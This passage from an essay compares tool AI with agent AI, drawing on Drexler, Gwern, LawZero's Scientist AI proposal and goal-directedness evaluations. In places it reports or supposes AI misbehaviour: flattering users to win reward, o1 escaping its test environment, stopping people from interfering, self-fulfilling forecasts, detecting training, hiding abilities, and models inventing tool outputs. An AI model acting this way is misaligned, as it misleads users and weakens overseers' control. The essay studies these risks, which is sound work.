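Developers could reward the system for advice that people accept, but this would give it an incentive to influence users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system receives a reward of 10 if the user follows a plan, and that a plain description of the plan persuades the user 50% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the plain description and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the flattering one, so a system that maximizes expected reward would choose the flattering description.

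In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes avoiding this problem by scoring advice by what would happen if the client took it. Both descriptions then score 10, so neither flattery nor honesty raises the score, and developers would have to reward accuracy separately. Drexler also warns that competition might favour systems with appealing messages, since customers may prefer an adviser who flatters them.

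Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be the best design, but denied that this was so obvious that his institute had been negligent in not discussing it. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls guessing that experts had good reasons not to worry about AI risk, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one of those reasons. He had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. This removed one reason for confidence in tool AI, though he did not say that he had given up the distinction.

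### Many services instead of one adviser

Drexler also questions the need for a single general system, whether it advises or acts. His report describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, with agents as one type of product among many. Each service does a bounded task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. The collection could therefore come to cover almost everything people want done, without any one system that rewrites itself and pursues long-range goals.

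Translation is Drexler's main example. A superb translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about those things. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and that task ends once the text is translated. If developers optimised the system for quality and efficiency, it would spend its computing power only on translating. Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent system to have a small, short-lived goal that gives it no reason to protect itself or gather resources.

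Drexler's proposal offers little reassurance to anyone who holds the capacity-centred view. He says that such services could empower bad actors, produce addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. The automated company in Carlsmith's report is an example of such behaviour, because its four programs jointly pursue higher earnings although none does so alone.

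Drexler expected competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is one of the main points his critics dispute.

### Why users would choose agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known case against tool AI. It argues that agents will outcompete tools commercially and also become more intelligent.

The commercial argument begins with the time it takes a person to read advice and act on it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up S when only part of a process gets faster:

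$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and the machine's part becomes k times faster. If the person takes half the time, S cannot exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. As the machine gets faster, removing the person also saves a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose a machine works for nine minutes and a person then checks the result for one. Removing the person would save only a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds and the whole process takes 65.4 seconds, so removing the person would make the process about 12 times faster.

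People may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mainly help prepare openings.

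Gwern's examples are mostly fast, frequent decisions, like those of a trading firm that competes over microseconds. Drexler was writing about strategic decisions, which are slower and rarer. A board of directors that meets once a month loses little by reading a report before it votes. Both could therefore be right about their own cases, though fewer decisions may be able to wait for a report as machines speed up the work between meetings.

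A tool can also become an agent without anyone deciding that it should. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for the later effects of recommendations, and a lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that the method could "lead the users toward a different state". The researcher also called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

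Even Google Maps may be a less clear example of a tool than Karnofsky thought. Gwern notes that its routes change the traffic, the traffic data flow back to Google, and Google doubtless runs constant experiments to increase use. If so, the system as a whole adjusts its behaviour to achieve a result in the world, although the part that calculates routes does not.

*Tools want to become agents* raises the possibility that a tool's best advice is to let it act. When someone asks for the best plan that uses the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than anything else they own. The user can refuse, but only by choosing a plan that the tool ranks lower.

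### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's more surprising claim is that a system that never acts will also think less well. He first argues that an agent can do everything a tool does by answering questions and taking no other action. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This shows only that agency need not hurt, so to show that it helps, Gwern relies on the fact that some information is worth far more than other information.

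Suppose a chemist wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. If someone else has tested it at random temperatures, the chemist will need roughly a thousand results before two are likely to fall close enough on either side of the answer. A chemist who chooses each test can start at 500, then try 750 if the compound survives or 250 if it doesn't. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε if the temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) if the chemist chooses them.

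Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system, from the inside of a single calculation to experiments in the world.

| What the system chooses | Example | Direct effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| How to calculate | Concentrating on part of an image; working longer on a hard question | None |
| How to learn | Picking the training examples that will teach it most | None |
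| How to design a network | Searching for better layers and settings | None |
| Which data to obtain | Asking for particular images, or finding them online | Small |
| What to try in the world | Moving a robot arm and seeing whether it grips | Can be large |

Choice also matters because records of expert behaviour leave out the mistakes that experts avoid. In Go, for example, strong players rarely play out a ladder, a chase across the board, when it's bound to fail. A program that has learned only from human games may therefore respond badly to one, while a program that plays its own games will have blundered into ladders and learned what to do.

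This argument is weak because it uses "action" too broadly. The first row of the table includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Modern translation systems rely on attention, and nobody fears losing control of them because of it. Choosing which inputs to weight may improve thinking without adding any of the goal-directed planning that Carlsmith worries about. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. A classifier that can search the internet for the most informative picture will learn better than one that chooses from a fixed set, so the pressure for better results favours systems that also act in their environment.

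Gwern and Drexler both cite research in which reinforcement learning discovered better designs for neural networks. Gwern counts it as evidence that agency makes AI more intelligent. Drexler describes the same work as a development service that produces a component for another system, and that system need not be able to redesign anything. On his account, the learning process has to explore, but the finished product does not. This seems the better description of that research, but developers would still be running increasingly capable learning processes that explore.

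### Learning with and without acting

AlphaFold is a good test case because it takes no action in the world. In a blind assessment in 2020, its median error in predicting a protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method had an error of 2.8. AlphaFold uses attention and passes its draft structure back through the network several times, so it makes choices of the kind in the table's first row, but none of the kind in the last.

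But AlphaFold's training data came from decades of action by experimenters, who grew crystals, fired X-rays at them and published well over 100,000 protein structures. AlphaFold shows that a system can perform extraordinarily well by prediction alone when other people have already run the experiments.

Go programs also had human records to learn from, but did better without them. The first AlphaGo learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, started from random play and learned only from its own games. AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

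| Match | Result | How people contributed to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 | It learned from human games before playing itself |
| A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days, against AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | It also started from human games |
| AlphaZero against the chess program Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | People wrote and tuned its rules for judging a position |

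These scores do not isolate the value of acting, because both of the older Go programs had also practised against themselves, and AlphaGo Zero had a better network design than the program it beat 100–0. A smaller experiment by Silver and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. They trained a network of the same design only to predict experts' moves. That network remained better at predicting those moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting to train. Predicting good players was therefore a different skill from playing well, which the self-taught program learned by acting.

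This fits Chai and Railton's view that every action is also an experiment. In the July 2026 update of their paper, they break agency into seven capacities: representing the situation, having goals, predicting what each action would achieve, choosing between actions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. These capacities support one another. For example, learning from a failed action leads to better plans. The earliest living agents had to survive with whatever abilities they had, and each improvement let their descendants solve harder problems.

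One of Chai and Railton's own examples weakens the link between agency and intelligence. They describe smart glasses that guide a wearer through a task. The glasses give an instruction, the wearer carries it out, and the glasses observe the result and adjust the next instruction. The glasses learn from the wearer's actions without acting themselves. Karnofsky's answer about data collection works the same way, and so would the chemist's ten tests if a program suggested each temperature and a technician ran the test.

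This arrangement fails when a system must take more actions to learn than a person can approve. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A person who approved one game every second, without sleeping, would need almost two months. Nobody had to approve them, though, because the program could only place stones on a simulated board, and a lost game wasted only a little electricity. Chai and Railton contrast such well-defined domains with the open world, where interactions are complex and people may not even agree on what counts as success. AlphaZero has goals, plans and learns from experience, and by most definitions it is more of an agent than a chatbot is. It is harmless because it acts in a closed world, where no chess move can earn it money or stop someone from switching it off. A builder of safe systems might therefore restrict where a system acts and what it knows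 about, instead of trying to remove its agency.

### Language models become agents

Language models at first seemed to support the case for tool AI. They acquired knowledge of law, chemistry and programming by learning to predict text, without acting in the world, and the early chatbots did nothing until prompted. In a discussion below *AGI isn’t just a technology*, a post that takes Gwern's side, one commenter objected that AI safety theorists had never predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Another replied that the models had learned to produce plans because people with goals wrote their training text. This commenter added that in June 2020 it took someone only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous.

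Both commenters were partly right. The gap was real, and it counts against any claim that a system must act for itself to gain broad knowledge. Like AlphaFold, the models learned from records of other people's actions. But the gap was easy to narrow. In 2023, Drexler looked back on his report and thought that language models largely fitted his picture of AI as services, but that they might also make general agents more directly accessible than people had thought.

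Developers first narrowed the gap between advising and acting with scaffolds. Chai and Railton give the example of an assistant asked to buy a cinema ticket. It checks the showings, reads reviews, considers what the person has liked before and buys the ticket. The underlying model could already describe each of these steps. The scaffold lets it carry them out and use the result of one to choose the next.

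Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks, not only to produce plausible text. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective makes them more driven, whether or not their developers want docile tools. It mentions OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 showed initiative in how it completed the task, but the example doesn't show that it had any aim beyond the one its testers had set. *AGI isn't just a technology* gives a reason to expect more such initiative: setting subgoals helps to solve hard problems, and one useful subgoal might be to stop people from interfering.

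AI companies now sell agents that can work on a task for hours, and researchers measure the agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. This history supports Gwern's commercial argument more clearly than the argument about intelligence. Companies could have sold only chatbots, but they built agents largely because customers wanted the work done for them.

### Research and the quality of feedback

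Research seems like a natural job for an AI adviser because it produces knowledge. When a system produces a mathematical proof, for example, people still decide what to do with it, as they would with a tool's output. But finding a hard proof usually involves choosing what to attempt, noticing what has failed and trying something else. If a system needs millions of attempts, a person can't approve each one, just as no one could have approved every game AlphaGo Zero played.

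All these attempts improve a system only as far as it can learn from their results. A proof checker shows exactly whether each formal step is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who has won, and a failed attempt does no damage. An experiment in AI training is slower and more expensive, and a small gain may be due to luck.

Human judgement can be a poor source of feedback. OpenAI used people's ratings to train its language models, and according to Gwern, fluent but wrong answers easily fooled the raters. This matters for Karnofsky's proposal because the user of a tool often has little evidence beyond the tool's own report. Gwern adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A manager who trusts a mistaken report will adopt the wrong method, even if the system was not trying to deceive anyone.

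## The Scientist AI proposal: cognitive power without goals

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a system that they hoped people could trust even when they couldn't check its reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this system, Scientist AI, as something like an idealised scientist who explains observations and has no stake in what happens next. Karnofsky had thought that a tool would lack goals because its program would only display the result of a calculation. That is harder to guarantee with neural networks, because nobody writes out their workings and training may give them unintended goals. Bengio's group therefore asks what kind of training would produce a very capable network without goals.

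Since June 2025, Bengio has pursued the idea at LawZero, a Montreal organisation that started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### The three pillars of agency

The proposal describes agency as having three pillars: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. It holds that people could lose control only of a system that has all three, because the system would need intelligence to find a way around its operators, affordances to carry it out, and goals to have a reason to try. Developers can therefore choose which pillar to weaken. The makers of a self-driving car weaken intelligence, in the sense that the car knows about little besides roads. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and it could only return probabilities. Removing one pillar should be enough in theory,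 but the proposal targets both goals and affordances because either safeguard might partly fail.

A later LawZero overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), says more cautiously that removing one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because even a system that only answers questions has some affordances through the people who read its answers. Its safety therefore depends mostly on removing goal-directedness.

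The group considers a system goal-directed if it has a preference between outcomes when all else is equal. By this criterion, a chess program is goal-directed, but an ordinary image classifier isn't unless its designers give one class double weight. Suppose a blurry photograph is 70% likely to show a cat and 30% likely to show a dog. The usual training objective, log likelihood, gives the best average score to a network whose stated probabilities match the real ones, so the network learns to answer 70% cat. If the designers count every dog twice, the best answer becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 54% cat. The photograph is the same, so the change reflects only the designers' decision that mistakes about dogs matter more.

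This example also shows how little the criterion requires, since a program biased towards dogs meets it without raising fears about loss of control. The preferences that matter for control are those about what happens after the system answers, and LawZero's later work concentrates on these.

### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two main parts. The world model generates causal theories that explain the data and assigns each a probability. The inference machine, which LawZero now calls the Predictor, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

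The proposal separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. A good world model could therefore be fairly compact, and developers could use it to generate as many practice cases for the inference machine as their computing power allowed.

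Much of the data would be text, and people write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform. A language model that learns to continue their sentences may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, or rewriting each text as a record that a particular source made a particular claim. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. After contextualization, the same pages show only that many people make the claim, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that this changes the training target from which words come next to whether a statement is true.

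The approach assumes that facts are usually the best explanation for what people say. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains reports from many hospitals. The assumption seems weaker when nearly everyone shares a mistake, because the mistake may explain what people say just as well as the truth would.

The system also has no memory between queries, and identical queries get the same answer. Bengio's group regards this as a further protection, because a system that pursues a goal over time needs somewhere to store it.

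### Two theories and one observation

Both parts of the system use Bayesian reasoning, which weights theories by how well they fit the evidence and how plausible they were beforehand. Let T be a theory, D the data, X a question and Y a possible answer:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T) \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The formula on the left updates the weight of each theory. The new weight is proportional to the starting weight, P(T), times the probability the theory assigned to the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so shorter theories start with more weight, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The formula on the right answers the question by averaging over all the theories.

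Suppose engineers want to know whether a new coolant will damage a factory's pipes. One theory is that it is harmless. The other is that it corrodes hot pipes, which takes three more bits to state, so the starting weights are 8 to 1. Then a pipe leaks during a trial. Ordinary wear would cause a leak in 10% of trials, and corrosion would cause one in 40%. Multiplying gives 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 for the harmless theory and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for corrosion, so their probabilities are now two-thirds and one-third.

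The engineers ask whether a pipe will burst within a year. The chance is 1% if the coolant is harmless and 50% if it is corrosive, so the overall chance is ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 50%, or about 17%. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would answer 1%. If the factory rejects any risk above 5%, the two methods lead to opposite decisions. *Superintelligent Agents* treats this averaging as a main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach, because with ordinary training a network can settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

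According to Fornasiere and colleagues, Scientist AI would have no drive to find out which theory is right, so it would report 17% and do nothing further. The engineers could still ask it which test would reduce the uncertainty most, and then cut open a pipe themselves. Karnofsky gave a similar answer to the objection that a tool must act to collect data.

Given the same theories, starting weights and data, about 17% is the only correct answer. Bengio's group wants every query to have a single correct answer like this, because a system that could choose between several might use the choice to influence people. Questions with impossible premises have no single correct answer. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the answer both hold, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this gives zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. The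 group would therefore have a guardrail reject contradictory questions, along with questions whose premises are extremely unlikely.

### More computing power

No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to estimate the average. More computing power should bring its estimates closer to the correct ones, because the training objective has only one best solution and the world model can supply unlimited practice cases. For this reason, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) predicts that Scientist AI will become safer with scale.

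By contrast, they expect agents to become more dangerous with more computing power. An agent with more computing power can make better plans for achieving its goal, even if its designers specified that goal badly. The paper retells a story, probably invented, about a factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, then huge, equally useless ones when the quota changed to weight. A cleverer manager would have met either quota more fully without helping the customers any more. A more capable agent would also be better at deceiving the people who might correct it.

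The contrast is convincing for hidden goals but not for misuse. A larger Scientist AI would also give better answers to someone designing a weapon, so on the capacity-centred view it becomes more dangerous with scale, as other systems do. More computing power also brings the system's answers closer to what the available evidence supports, but they can still be wrong if data is missing.

### How a predictor might still steer the world

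A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent would do. A short program could query the system for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The program would provide the memory that the system lacks. *Superintelligent Agents* acknowledges this and proposes that another copy of the system should estimate the risk of harm from each answer and withhold any answer whose risk exceeds a set threshold.

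Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. Nobody could then ask how an expert chemist would make LSD. But a user could ask about a series of chemical reactions without mentioning a chemist, so blocking harmful answers would depend mostly on the harm filter. The filter protects people only as long as whoever runs the system leaves it on.

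Even without such a program, predictions can change what they predict. Suppose that if the system publishes a 20% chance of a bank failing, most customers leave their money where it is and the chance really is 20%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance becomes 99%. Either forecast is correct once people have read it, but the outcome is easier to predict in the second case. When the forecast matches the true probability p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20% and about 0.01 at 99%. A system that had learned to maximise its long-run accuracy, and had no other goal, would therefore publish 99% and could ruin the bank.

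The 2025 paper suggests asking for the probability assuming that nobody will see the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail under each forecast the system might publish. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to these questions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice between self-consistent forecasts to the scaffold, which would follow rules that people had written and audited, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Under a sensible rule, the system would publish 20%, but the people who wrote it would then have chosen an outcome for the bank, so the system as a whole still has some agency. However, people can inspect a written rule, whereas they might not notice a preference inside a neural network.

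The Predictor must learn without any such preference. Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward or penalise it for the effects of its answers after release, a condition they call consequence invariance. Their formal definition again relies on symmetry. In one example, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecasts influence each step. Nothing in the starting beliefs distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must behave the same way if the two are swapped. It therefore can't steer the counter towards +5 from every position, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5.

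It could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero stays in place when left and right are swapped. The definition therefore rules out some goals but allows others, and the paper leaves open how much protection it would give in a world with less tidy symmetries. The paper applies the definition to the training process and doesn't require every network produced along the way to meet it, since a half-trained network will break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes.

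### What the safety theorem proves

A trained network only approximates the ideal solution. One of the two failures that *Superintelligent Agents* discusses is that training may miss a good theory altogether, as a climber with only an altimeter can't tell whether there is a higher mountain elsewhere. Giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed would help, but it wouldn't supply one that nobody has thought of.

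Training may also get the details of a theory slightly wrong. Developers could estimate the size of such errors and allow for them. If the system estimates a 4% risk that a coolant will burst a pipe, give or take three percentage points, a factory with a 5% limit should refuse the coolant because the risk could be as high as 7%.

A hidden goal would be worse than either kind of error, because the network's mistakes could then all favor that goal. The 2025 paper gives a reason to think this is unlikely. A theory that contains a secret agenda takes longer to describe, so it starts with a much lower probability. But this reason applies to the theories, and a goal might still arise in the network that estimates their probabilities.

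The main theorem in the July 2026 paper deals with this possibility. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing none. They sort all the possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training, then:

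$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short. The dangerous share in each band can't exceed C × R, so neither can the average over all the bands. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and the authors say that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

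They argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 healthy users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10 to the power of 20,000.

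Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration makes the danger look much rarer than it may be, because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor could misjudge all 10,000 moments without any remarkable coincidence if it had one false belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors had little effect on the training error. How far this undermines the bound is unknown.

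The case for a small C seems stronger because it depends on something developers control. If training never uses information about the effects of answers, it has no direct way to search for Predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that training rewards.

Even if both numbers are small, the theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. A further limitation, according to the paper, is that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words. The design's Explainer proposes reasons in plain language, and the Predictor estimates whether each one is true. This should expose much of what the network relies on, but it could miss knowledge that is never put into a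 sentence.

### Competing with agents

The 2025 paper accepts that companies and countries have strong incentives to build agents. It suggests that governments might find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits. This depends on how useful a system without goals can be.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the rest of the system can be as active as its builders like. A scaffold can search databases, run code and call other programs, as long as the Predictor doesn't learn to steer the world through those actions. But developers can't train the Predictor on the consequences of its own behaviour. If Gwern is right about where intelligence comes from, they lose a lot of capability by giving that up, and the paper has no experiments that measure the loss.

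Bengio's group also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, so it can't fall far behind them in capability. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Companies could use Scientist AI this way and still sell agents, which makes this the proposal's most plausible route into business. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the system would install the patch only if the predicted risks fell within set limits. The paper also recommends independent checks. However, the agent would still have its own goals and tools, and if the Predictor failed to foresee a new kind of attack, it would let the attack through.

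### What LawZero had done by late 2026

By late 2026, LawZero had published designs, arguments and the safety theorem, but there was no public sign of a Scientist AI that could match a leading language model. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component still to come. The July paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components at scale.

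LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, either by blanking out parts of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from a few examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers sometimes use blanking during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This could matter for any safety test that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment doesn't show whether LawZero's own design works.

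The first usable version would probably offer weaker protection than the theorem describes. The 2025 plan's short-term step is to adapt an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, into a guardrail. Only the long-term step involves training a system from scratch on the Bayesian objective.

The July paper also proposes a way to test the theorem's assumptions. Researchers would train many networks, sort them by training error and search for dangerous ones with similar errors. If they found many, R could not be as small as the safety case requires. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, since the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible networks.

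## Measuring goal-directedness separately from ability

Anyone who claims to have built a highly capable system without goals needs a way to check. Ordinary tests don't provide one because, like Legg and Hutter's formula, they can give the same low score to a model that can't do a task and to one that doesn't use the abilities it has. Teachers face the same problem when a pupil does badly in an exam, and one way to resolve it is to test the pupil on each part of the work separately.

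Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to AI. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by comparing the model's score with the score it could have reached:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

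Each S is an average score on the task. The actual score is the model's own, and the random score is that of a policy that picks actions at random. The best score is the highest average that any policy with the model's level of ability could reach.

Suppose a strong model scores 6 on a task where its abilities would allow 10 and random actions earn 2. Its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. A weak model scores 5, which is the most its abilities allow, so its goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (5 − 2), or 1. The weak model does worse on the task but is more goal-directed. A model that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative number. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do.

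### Estimating what a model could have done

The actual and random scores are easy to obtain. To estimate the best possible score, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones, tested each model on the smaller tasks separately, and calculated how well it should do on the full task if it used the same skill there. All the tasks take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model types an action, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another, and the program returns the result.

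| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible two-block tower without knowing the heights | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite disturbances | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
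| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights | All five |

In the third task, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the program has a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its reply.

For the first task, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task by adding errors from this record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. Suppose the true heights are 7, 8 and 9 centimetres and the errors are +1.2, −0.3 and 0. The estimates are 8.2, 7.7 and 9, so the simulated model picks the first and third blocks and builds a tower of 16 centimetres instead of 17. The average over 10,000 such rounds is the score for a model that measures as well in the full task as it does with a single block. A model that reaches this score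 gets full marks for goal-directedness, even if its measuring skills are poor.

### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies.

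Several models used their abilities fully on the cognitive-effort task, but none clearly did on the information-gathering task or the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest on those two, and the results are uncertain enough that both models may have used their abilities fully.

The models most often failed by measuring too little. Each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and the models were told that repeating measurements helps. Yet every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 centimetres for one and 10.29 for another. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Because a single measurement of a block that size is typically off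 by about a centimetre, the model couldn't tell which of the two was taller. Averaging 25 measurements would have reduced the error to about 0.2 centimetres.

Goal-directedness did not simply follow task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers as well within it as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower, like the strong model in the worked example. The researchers found that the drop in measuring was not explained by the fact that language models often get worse as a conversation grows longer.

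The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and two simpler tests gave similar rankings. One counted how many measurements a model took before it settled on a height. The other let a 15-block tower fall and recorded how far the model rebuilt it. The agreement is encouraging, though the rebuilding results did not match the rankings for the Gemini models, three of the eight tested.

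Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance. The effect was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measuring skills allowed, so a bland prompt doesn't fully explain its low effort.

It is harder to say whether newer models are more goal-directed. The two highest scorers were the newest Anthropic and Google models tested, but GPT-4o had the same weakness as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Eight models from three companies are too few to separate the effect of a model's generation from the effect of how each company trains its models.

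### What a low score can mean

The method assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If a model holds back there too, the method underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. A model that hid an ability in every test would appear to use its abilities fully. In the worked example, if the small tasks had suggested a limit of 7 for the strong model instead of 10, its result would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 with no change in its behaviour on the main task.

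The model must also be able to combine the small tasks, or a low score may reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. They also excluded runs that were unfinished after roughly a hundred steps. Such runs were rare among the larger models, but excluding them could inflate the score of a model that had lost track of the task.

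A model may also score low because it has a different goal from the one being tested. Developers train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be doing what its training rewarded. It may instead be showing restraint. Everitt and colleagues point out that people want to make money, but not by fraud. A model that could earn more through fraud but refused would score below 1 on a test that counted only money.

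These limits matter for the agency-centred view because its main concern is goals that nobody assigned. The block tests measure how much effort a model puts into the goal in its instructions. A model with a hidden goal might put little or much effort into stacking blocks, so its score would not distinguish it from a model without one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its model's internal activity. It accepts that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. In its experiments, an agent coped well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an instrumental goal first. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also tested whether the agent represented facts relevant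 to its goal. They used probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe could show that a failing agent still represents the goal. However, a network may contain information without using it to choose actions, so a successful probe is only partial evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

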